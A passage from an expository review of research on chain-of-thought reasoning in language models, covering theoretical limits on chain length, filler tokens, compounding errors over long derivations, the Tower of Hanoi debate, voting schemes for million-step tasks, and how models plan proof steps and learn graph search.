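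### How many steps a problem needs

Longer chains take more time and money, so developers try to shorten them. Amiri and colleagues proved minimum chain lengths for several tasks, using a simplified transformer with "hard" attention. In this model, each attention head, the part of a layer that looks up information, reads from exactly one position.

| Task | Minimum chain length, up to a constant factor | Best chain they give |
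|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path joins two points in a network with E links and V points | E log V | E log V |

The best chain for parity records whether the count of 1s is even or odd after each bit. The multiplication chain uses the Fourier transform and is much shorter than the method taught in school, which takes about N² steps.

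To prove the bound for parity, Amiri and colleagues first set some of the input bits to values that draw the attention heads to those bits, so that each number inside the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each written token determines the whole chain, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so a chain that short can't give the right answer for every input. The argument doesn't apply to a question such as "Are all the bits 1?", because a single 0 settles it and one attention head can find that 0.

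Transformers trained on strings of up to 500 bits still learned parity when the chain included only every second or third running result, but not when it skipped many more. Amiri and colleagues also found that on parity and multiplication problems, the chains of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, grew at least in proportion to the problem's length.

These bounds apply to the hardest inputs and to hard attention, whereas real transformers spread their attention over many positions. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn much shorter chains. Some theoretical transformers can compute parity without a chain, so Pan and colleagues overstate the limits of fixed depth when they list parity among the problems it rules out. In practice, parity on long strings is still hard for transformers to learn without a chain. Every bit can change the answer, and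 only very finely tuned weights represent such a function, so training has difficulty finding those weights. With a chain, each step depends on just one new bit and the previous result. Written steps can therefore make a problem learnable even when some set of weights could solve it without them.

### Dots in place of steps

In 2022, LaMDA did no better with a row of dots in place of its chain of thought than with no chain at all. Li and colleagues' construction suggests a reason. Each step in a real chain records a value that the model can use from its first layer when computing the next step, but a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed. Later positions can still use the calculations performed at a dot, but only in higher layers. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

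In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) devised a task for which extra parallel work should be enough. The model receives a list of entries and has to decide whether any three add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and dropping the tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model can use the dots to calculate the sums of all the pairs at once, then check in the next layer whether a third entry brings any of those sums to zero.

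Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on this task. For lists of 12 entries, it scored 100 percent with dots and only 66 percent, close to chance, without them. For lists of six entries, it could learn the task with or without dots.

The model learned to use dots only under special conditions. Half its training examples contained dots, and half contained written chains that listed the pair sums, which don't depend on one another. When trained on dots alone, the model was about 71 percent accurate on lists of 14, no better than when it answered immediately. In eight of nine runs, chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Most written reasoning has such dependent steps, so it's unsurprising that prompted models of the time couldn't use dots. Pfau and colleagues found no benefit from dots in the published tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude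 2.

Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent when it had to answer at once and 51 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Repeating the problem five times helped about as much. When allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 91 percent. The effect of filler varied between models. On generated arithmetic it had no effect on GPT-4, and it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53 to 32 percent.

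Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 to see how it used the filler dots. In one task, a chain of equations in which each value depends on the one before, filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. The intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, so the model seemed to be spreading a single pass over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Swapping the stored contents of the filler positions between two problems changed the answer in about 35 percent of cases, which shows that the model was using those contents.

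These results fit the theory. A transformer given a polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so if the conjecture holds, that many dots would not be enough for it to follow long lists of cup instructions. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity with hard attention requires the number of dots to grow faster than any polynomial.

It's less clear which models can use filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler didn't help models that scored zero without it, and that some kinds, such as lists of animals, severely hurt performance. Yet *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points in small open models, which tended to benefit more than larger ones. Its tests used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, so they may not measure the same ability as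 the arithmetic tests.

### From possible weights to a useful prompt

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on a million examples for each of four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were nearly perfect, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Models trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60 percent, even with five layers. The arithmetic model trained on worked solutions also handled problems slightly longer than any it had seen. So training can find good weights given plenty of suitable worked solutions, but ordinary text may not supply them for every kind of problem.

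The theorems also don't explain how a prompt elicits a chain, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, argue that explanations based on depth leave out the model's uncertainty about which task to perform. In their theory, ordinary exemplars help the model identify the task, while exemplars with written steps show it how to break the task into smaller ones it learned in pretraining. This would help explain why exemplars with invalid reasoning kept most of their benefit in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The theory also implies that a prompt can't supply a subtask the model never learned.

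The limit on depth may explain little of the gains on GSM8K. The theorems show that a fixed number of layers fails once problems are long enough, but GSM8K problems take only a few steps and large models have dozens of layers. A more likely obstacle is the difficulty of learning to do several steps in one pass. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that the training data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of steps. Writing the steps out lets a model use skills it learned separately.

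The constructions also assume that the transformer gets every step right. A real model may write a wrong value, which later steps then read as input.

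## How errors accumulate in long derivations

A model can be very reliable at each step and still fail at a long derivation, because the conclusion may depend on every step being correct. Researchers disagree about how severely this limits language models. Much of the dispute is about where errors occur and whether the model corrects them.

### A constant chance of error

In the simplest account, a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step derivation succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

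In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for task length. A model's success rate falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, which gives the last column of this table.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
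| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The per-step accuracy p must be about 0.9993 for a 1,000-step derivation to have an even chance of being correct. Sinha and colleagues find the same arithmetic encouraging, because raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes derivations ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of short problems.

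Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that compounding errors are a fundamental limit on language models. Multiplication of long numbers became a standard example. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. If it writes 272 for the first product, it will reach 1,682 even if it adds correctly. The school method needs 25 single-digit products for two five-digit numbers and 100 for two ten-digit numbers, plus carrying and adding. If a model has 99 percent accuracy on each product, it would get all of them right 78 percent of the time in the smaller problem and 37 percent in the larger one.

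Real errors are less evenly spread than a constant error rate per step implies. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a long output depends on a few key tokens, which have a much higher error rate than the rest, and that the rest are almost always right. Suppose a derivation of 1,000 steps has 10 hard ones, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and the model never fails on the others. It then succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A derivation of 2,000 steps with the same 10 hard ones would do just as well, whereas under a constant error rate its chance would fall to about 36 percent. This advantage depends on hard steps making up a smaller share of longer derivations, which may be the case for routine algebra but not for a difficult proof.

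The simple formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a model makes a mistake at one step in 100 but corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is one in 1,000, and it completes a 100-step derivation correctly about 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

### Carrying out a plan that is already known

A model that fails at a long problem may have chosen the wrong steps or made mistakes in carrying out the right ones. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that involves no choice of steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

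They first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping a running total.

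Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but they made more errors when it contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

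Chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove the effect, but the Qwen3 reasoning models didn't show it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the text before them. But these models also start each turn without their reasoning from previous turns, and their chains didn't refer back to earlier answers. That could explain the result just as well, and deleting old turns from the history also helped models without built-in reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model can stay accurate after making a mistake in the chain it is currently writing.

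Prompting the models to check their work helped only a little. Gemma3 models instructed to verify the total on every turn did better at first, but their longer replies soon filled the available context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps.

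Sums allow shortcuts because their terms can be added in any order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and using one again brought large gains.

### The puzzles of *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder, and used a simulator to check every move.

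| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for n = 3 |
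| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model solved almost no puzzles beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse".

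Models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, even though most models were far below their output limits. This decline was clearest in o3-mini. For two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

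The share of puzzles a model solves can collapse as they get longer even if its error rate per move stays constant, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning. A model that gets 99 percent of its moves right would solve 53 percent of six-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 63 moves, but only 8 percent of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6 percent of nine-disk puzzles. Other results are harder to explain with a constant error rate, which would put the first mistake at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. It also went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because solutions are scarce on the web.

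### Lawsen's reply and later tests

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiments had mistaken limits on writing out the answer for an inability to solve the puzzles. The comment, written mostly by the model Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. In another person's replication, a model had stopped listing moves with the remark "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

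Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original experiments had included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing the program is also a different task from listing the moves, because the program is a textbook exercise and a computer carries out the 32,767 moves. The result shows that the models knew the method, but they may still be unable to follow it reliably for hundreds of moves.

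Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, and in their revised paper they dropped towers of more than 12 disks and kept River Crossing below six pairs. They replied that the remaining failures come far too early for output limits to explain. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen's corrected estimate also shows most models collapsing well before they run out of tokens, which Lawsen attributes to models ending their answers early rather than being cut off. Stopping early could explain a truncated list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

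Later work has tried to separate these explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Hanoi task in stages instead of asking for all the moves at once. It interprets the shrinking reasoning chains as a sign that models abandon an attempt when a complete answer looks impractical. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided puzzles with exponentially long solutions and still found that models fail sharply at greater depth, even on chains of links where only one next step was available.

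The reasoning models of early 2025 could give a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry out a few hundred moves in one attempt. This is the finding left by the dispute, and it is narrower than either paper's title suggests.

### Measurements from 2026

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require turning one arrangement of objects into another through a series of fixed operations. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of the puzzles that needed 10 operations, 34 percent of those that needed 30, and under 10 percent of those that needed more than 50. Accuracy fell faster than it would at a constant error rate per operation, since a rate that gives 78 percent at 10 operations would give 47 percent at 30 and 29 percent at 50.

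Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises along the chain because the model's attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows. In their fit, the rate grows by about a tenth of a percentage point with every step. They also found that one error makes the next more likely. But some of the extra decline may come from planning, because the model has to find the operations as well as apply them, and deeper puzzles are harder to search. Further training on solutions of ideal length added less than three points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence of an architectural ceiling. They estimate that accuracy drops below half at a depth of between 19 and 31 operations. GPT-5's 2,176 additions show that this ceiling doesn't apply to every kind of long calculation.

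Researchers have mostly tested the newest models on long practical tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), models completed command-line tasks made up of several segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. Over six segments, their overall success rates were 47 percent and 16 percent. The per-segment averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the overall success rate by definition. The figures therefore illustrate compounding but don't test whether the error rate is constant.

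In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for animated three-dimensional scenes, scores generally fell as the number of stages rose. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a program that lets it run and revise code, so the length of sequence a model can handle depends partly on the software around it.

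Letting a model work longer doesn't always lower its accuracy. *Odysseys* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 long tasks on the web and found that raising the limit from 100 to 200 actions increased its rate of perfect results from 44.5 to 76.5 percent, while its progress per action hardly changed. But a false line in a proof invalidates every later step that depends on it, whereas a wrong click is usually easy to undo. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that the largest class of long-range error in long data analyses was wrong intermediate results carried over from earlier turns, even where the work in the current turn was correct.

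A model has to find such an error before it can repair it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in records of other runs. On long software tasks, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step 26.8 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 7.2 percent of the time. On short scientific tasks, accuracy reached 63.2 percent. Identifying the exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores probably understate how often a model could recover.

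### A million steps without an error

One way to limit the accumulation of errors in a long task is to check each step before taking the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

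Each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the solution method, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history so that earlier text can't interfere. The system makes several calls for each move and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often.

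If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a margin of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured, a margin of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion. A million such decisions then have about a 99.9 percent chance of all being correct. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The method works badly if each call covers many moves, because the computation required grows exponentially with that number.

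The result shows that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable long process. But this depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step and on errors differing between attempts. One move out of the million took 18 votes, and in the wrong replies the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that such cases can make the method fail. They applied it to Checkers Jumping, again with the solution strategy in the prompt. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, that answer wins 23 percent of votes that require a lead of three and under 2 percent of those that require a lead of ten. With one move per call, o4-mini failed on puzzles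 with more than 11 checkers of each colour.

Pushkin and Abbé restore some context when one-move answers disagree by having the model write out eight moves at a time, from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move. A bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with as many as 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves. Different models found different moves hard, so combining several models might also help.

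Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the plan. Their prompt reduces the puzzle to two rules: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and on the other turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they let the model divide the problem into parts itself and used votes to choose both the divisions and the answers. It solved every five-digit problem and 95 percent of six-digit ones. But multiplication has a known procedure and a single right result for each part. In a proof, different next lines may all be valid, so a vote that counts exact matches can split among them, and it doesn't show which line leads to the theorem.

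## How models choose among several valid proof steps

Proof planning means choosing a valid next step that leads to the goal. It gets harder as the number of valid next steps (the branching factor) increases. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found that a prompted model usually wrote valid steps but often chose ones that did not lead to the goal. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting would not be enough for mathematics. Later experiments show that training can greatly improve how models choose steps, and that some apparent planning failures occur because the model misreads a long list of facts.

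### Logic problems with invented words

Ordinary word problems are a poor test of planning because a model's training data may include the facts, or even the answers. Saparov and He wrote a program that generates new logic problems and named the collection PrOntoQA. The program first builds an ontology, here a chain of 3 to 10 categories. Each category belongs to at most one broader category and may have one property. The program then places an individual in one of the categories and moves up the chain, one "hop" at a time, until the proof is long enough. A simple grammar turns the facts and the proof into English.

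In the paper's main example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous. Several more facts about mammals and vertebrates follow. The model must decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The proof takes two hops, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous. Both hops use modus ponens. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore.

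A model could answer this question from general knowledge, so the fictional version of PrOntoQA replaces the categories with made-up words such as "wumpus" and "zumpus". Two other versions use real words. The facts in the "true" version match the real world, while those in the "false" version mostly contradict it, for instance by stating that all mammals are cats.

In early versions of Saparov and He's problems, only one sentence mentioned the property in the question, so a model could answer without reasoning by finding that sentence and checking whether it contained "not". InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback, answered these problems almost perfectly. To block this shortcut, the final program adds a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category.

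### Grading each step

The sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate each line of the model's chain of thought back into a logical formula and check it against the facts and the earlier lines. Saparov and He grade every step on validity, atomicity and utility.

A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rule that the exemplars use. It is broadly valid if it also needs a rule that combines two general statements, such as inferring that cats are mammals because cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. Any other step is invalid. A step is atomic if it applies a rule once, and non-atomic if it skips an intermediate step. Utility concerns planning, and a step is misleading if it starts from statements in the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it.

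| Last line so far | Next line | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is not herbivorous | Strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Fae is a cat | Every cat is a mammal | Broadly valid, misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

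"Fae is a mammal" is true and follows from the facts by the right rule, so a checker that tested only validity would accept it. But it doesn't help determine whether Fae is herbivorous.

Only the step that leaves the correct proof counts as misleading. If the model then writes that Fae is a vertebrate and an animal, those steps start outside the correct proof, and the program grades them as correct. A chain can therefore consist almost entirely of steps graded as correct and still fail to reach the conclusion because of one misleading step. The program accepts a whole proof if some path of acceptable steps connects the given facts to the conclusion, even if the chain contains detours.

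### What the models got wrong

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with 400 problems each, on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of several sizes. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the problems required one, three or five hops. The facts appeared either in the order the proof uses them ("bottom-up") or in the reverse order ("top-down"). Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance, so most of the findings are about that model.

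The model handled one-hop and three-hop problems well. On five-hop fictional problems with the facts in reverse order, it produced a valid proof 54.5 percent of the time, which Saparov and He describe as chance level. But the model was doing more than guessing, which would get about half of the true-or-false answers right without producing a proof. It did much better with real-world facts, where it could use background knowledge to skip steps, and its accuracy did not drop from three hops to five.

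In the five-hop fictional experiments, 93.2 percent of the model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4 percent were broadly valid and 5.9 percent were invalid (the published figures add up to slightly more than 100). These shares alone don't show that planning was the problem. A five-hop proof has 11 sentences, so if 5.9 percent of sentences were invalid at random, about half of all proofs would contain an invalid one.

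To find where proofs went wrong, Saparov and He looked for the first step in each failed proof that was not strictly valid, atomic and correct. Most often this step was valid but misleading, and it was much less often invalid. In smaller models, the first error was more often an invalid step or a skipped one.

One five-hop problem shows how a misleading step can lead to an invalid one. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The model correctly derives "Alex is a dumpus". The text states that dumpuses are not hot, which would answer the question, but the model instead uses the fact that dumpuses are vumpuses. It goes one category further and runs out of facts. It then invents a link back to zumpus, the starting category, and finishes with "Alex is feisty. True", although the correct answer is "False".

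Some correct proofs contain a misleading step. In general, though, the longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

### Voting and search by example

Greedy decoding commits the model to a single chain, so using the same model differently might have fixed the problem. Saparov and He tried two such changes on the five-hop, reverse-order fictional problems.

The model wrote 40 chains for each problem at a temperature of 0.7. A program grouped the chains that expressed the same proof, summed the scores in each group based on the probability the model gave each chain, and kept the proof with the highest total. The chosen proof was valid for 56 percent of problems, compared with 54.5 percent for a single greedy chain. When the chosen proof was wrong, the model had given it a higher overall probability than it gave the right one, so sampling more chains would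 not change the outcome.

The other remedy replaced exemplars that showed only the shortest proof with ones that showed a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then returns to the last fork to try another. Saparov and He hoped that the model would learn to recover from wrong turns. With these exemplars, the model reached 55 percent.

Each of these trials used only 100 problems, so a gain of up to about ten points could have gone undetected, but the results do rule out a much larger one. They also show that eight exemplars can do little to teach a search procedure to a model that doesn't already use one, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that exemplars mostly convey the form of an answer.

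### Does the result carry over to mathematics?

Prompting fails on some of Saparov and He's problems, even though these use only a small part of the reasoning that mathematics requires. Saparov and He argue that mathematical proofs are harder, in part because they have a much higher branching factor and so need better planning. They suggest adding explicit search, for example in neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to a program that works on formal symbols.

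In PrOntoQA's fictional problems, a category leads to at most one broader category and one property, so there are at most two valid next steps at any point. Ordinary algebra has no such limit, because *x* = *y* implies *xz* = *yz* for any *z*. If every point offers *b* next steps and the shortest proof has *D* steps, trying every sequence of that length takes time proportional to *b*ᴰ. Five steps with two choices each give 32 sequences, whereas 20 steps with ten choices each give 10²⁰.

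A good prover, however, faces fewer choices than the raw number. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes ways to reduce the search. Working forward from the assumptions and backward from the goal until the two searches meet cuts the time to about 2*b*^(D/2), or 2 × 10¹⁰ in the larger example. A prover can also find every tenth step first and then fill in the gaps. Search time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but in a good system the effective branching factor that remains after such guidance is not much above 1. A 100-step proof corresponds to about 80 million possibilities if that factor is 1.2, and about 10³⁰ if it is 2.

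In mathematics, a model's choice among valid proof steps depends partly on how well its knowledge narrows the options. PrOntoQA's fictional version deliberately removes such knowledge, and the same model did much better when the facts were familiar. Textbook exercises are closer to the familiar case, but a theorem in a new field may be closer to the fictional one.

The evidence is also narrow in ways that Saparov and He acknowledge. They tested one rule of deduction, proofs of at most five hops, and very simple sentences. Their main results come from a single model from September 2022. These results support the claim that prompting could not make that model plan reliably, but not the much stronger claim that no language model can learn to plan. Saparov and He propose using PrOntoQA as training data.

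### How far ahead a model has to look

Lookahead is a better measure than length of how hard a proof is to plan. It is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which next step is right. Each round takes every statement that the previous round reached and adds whatever follows from it in one step. Length is a poor measure because even a thousand-line proof requires no choices if every line has only one possible successor.

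Suppose Alice is a mammal, and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals are warm-blooded and have fur. Anyone warm-blooded can shiver, and anyone with fur sheds. The first round of search reaches "warm-blooded" and "has fur", neither of which is the goal. The second round reaches "can shiver" through "warm-blooded", so "warm-blooded" is the right first step and the lookahead is 2. The search can also stop early, as soon as every path still open goes through the same first step. If nothing followed from having fur, two rounds would be enough even if the goal were 50 steps away.

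PrOntoQA's fictional problems require very little lookahead. At the last fork, the goal is one of the next steps, so the lookahead is 1. At earlier forks, the wrong choice is a property from which nothing further follows, as the second round shows. When the model failed to use the premise that dumpuses are not hot, it missed an answer one step away. The experiment is evidence that InstructGPT could miss very easy choices, but it doesn't show how models handle choices that require looking further ahead.

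### Training small transformers to search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* whether a transformer can learn to look further ahead if it gets as much training data as it needs. They represented proof search as a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links. Each point stands for a statement and each link for a rule, so "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" becomes a link from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice has fur". The model receives the links, a starting point and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal without writing any intermediate steps.

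Random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did badly on larger ones. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues therefore generated a "balanced" training set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on that set was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points, with lookaheads of up to 20. A model trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 also did well on 13 and 14, but not on anything larger.

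The researchers then examined how the trained models found the path. For each point, the model stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap. For example, if 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the model records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, much as a transformer can merge neighbouring cup instructions in pairs. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, which helps explain why they failed on lookaheads longer than those in their training data.

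With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, fewer runs learned the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't reliably help. A three-layer model could learn to write out the steps of a depth-first search, but it still had more trouble with larger graphs, and larger models used more computation to learn the same thing.

These models were tiny, some with only 16 numbers per token in their internal state, so their behaviour is weak evidence about large language models. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues say much larger models might behave differently, and suggest starting with easy problems and gradually making them harder.

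### A theory of learned search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves results about finding a path both by writing out a search and by looking ahead inside the network. The proofs cover depth-first search on graphs that may contain loops and dead ends, and are checked in Lean.

Two layers are enough for a written search. The first copies information from each token to the next, which lets the model identify the points each link joins and the moves it has already made. In the second, one attention head gives more weight to points the search has not yet visited, and another gives more weight to going back to the previous fork. The head for unvisited points has the stronger signal, so the model goes back only when nothing new is left to try. A single layer would have to be far wider to do this, because the size it needs for *N* points grows with *N*², compared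 with roughly *N* log *N* for two layers.

Extra layers let a model look further ahead before it writes a proof step. A transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 129 for ten. A model with dozens of layers is therefore unlikely to be too shallow to look far ahead, but the width it needs still grows with the number of points.

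Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer searcher, and that it then works on graphs that weren't in its training data. In a small experiment, the trained model learned to make correct moves on 300 random graphs of 16 points. But the proof fixes the first layer and part of the second in advance, and every training example is a relabelled copy of one carefully chosen graph. The result shows that ordinary training can find such a procedure under favourable conditions. It doesn't contradict the earlier difficulties on larger graphs, or show that a language model learns the procedure from text.

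### Longer lookahead through a curriculum

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tried the gradual approach on pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. Each problem lists facts about made-up properties in English, and the model has to give the next proof step without first writing out a chain of thought. Training starts with short lookaheads and lengthens them each time the model reaches 98 percent accuracy.

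Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, reached 98 percent on problems with lookaheads of up to 256 when trained with a curriculum that gradually raised the maximum lookahead. With the same amount of computation but no curriculum, it stalled at about 45 percent. On lookaheads of up to 128, both methods worked, but the curriculum needed less computation. The increases had to be small, since training got stuck at 128 when the maximum lookahead rose by 64 at a time.

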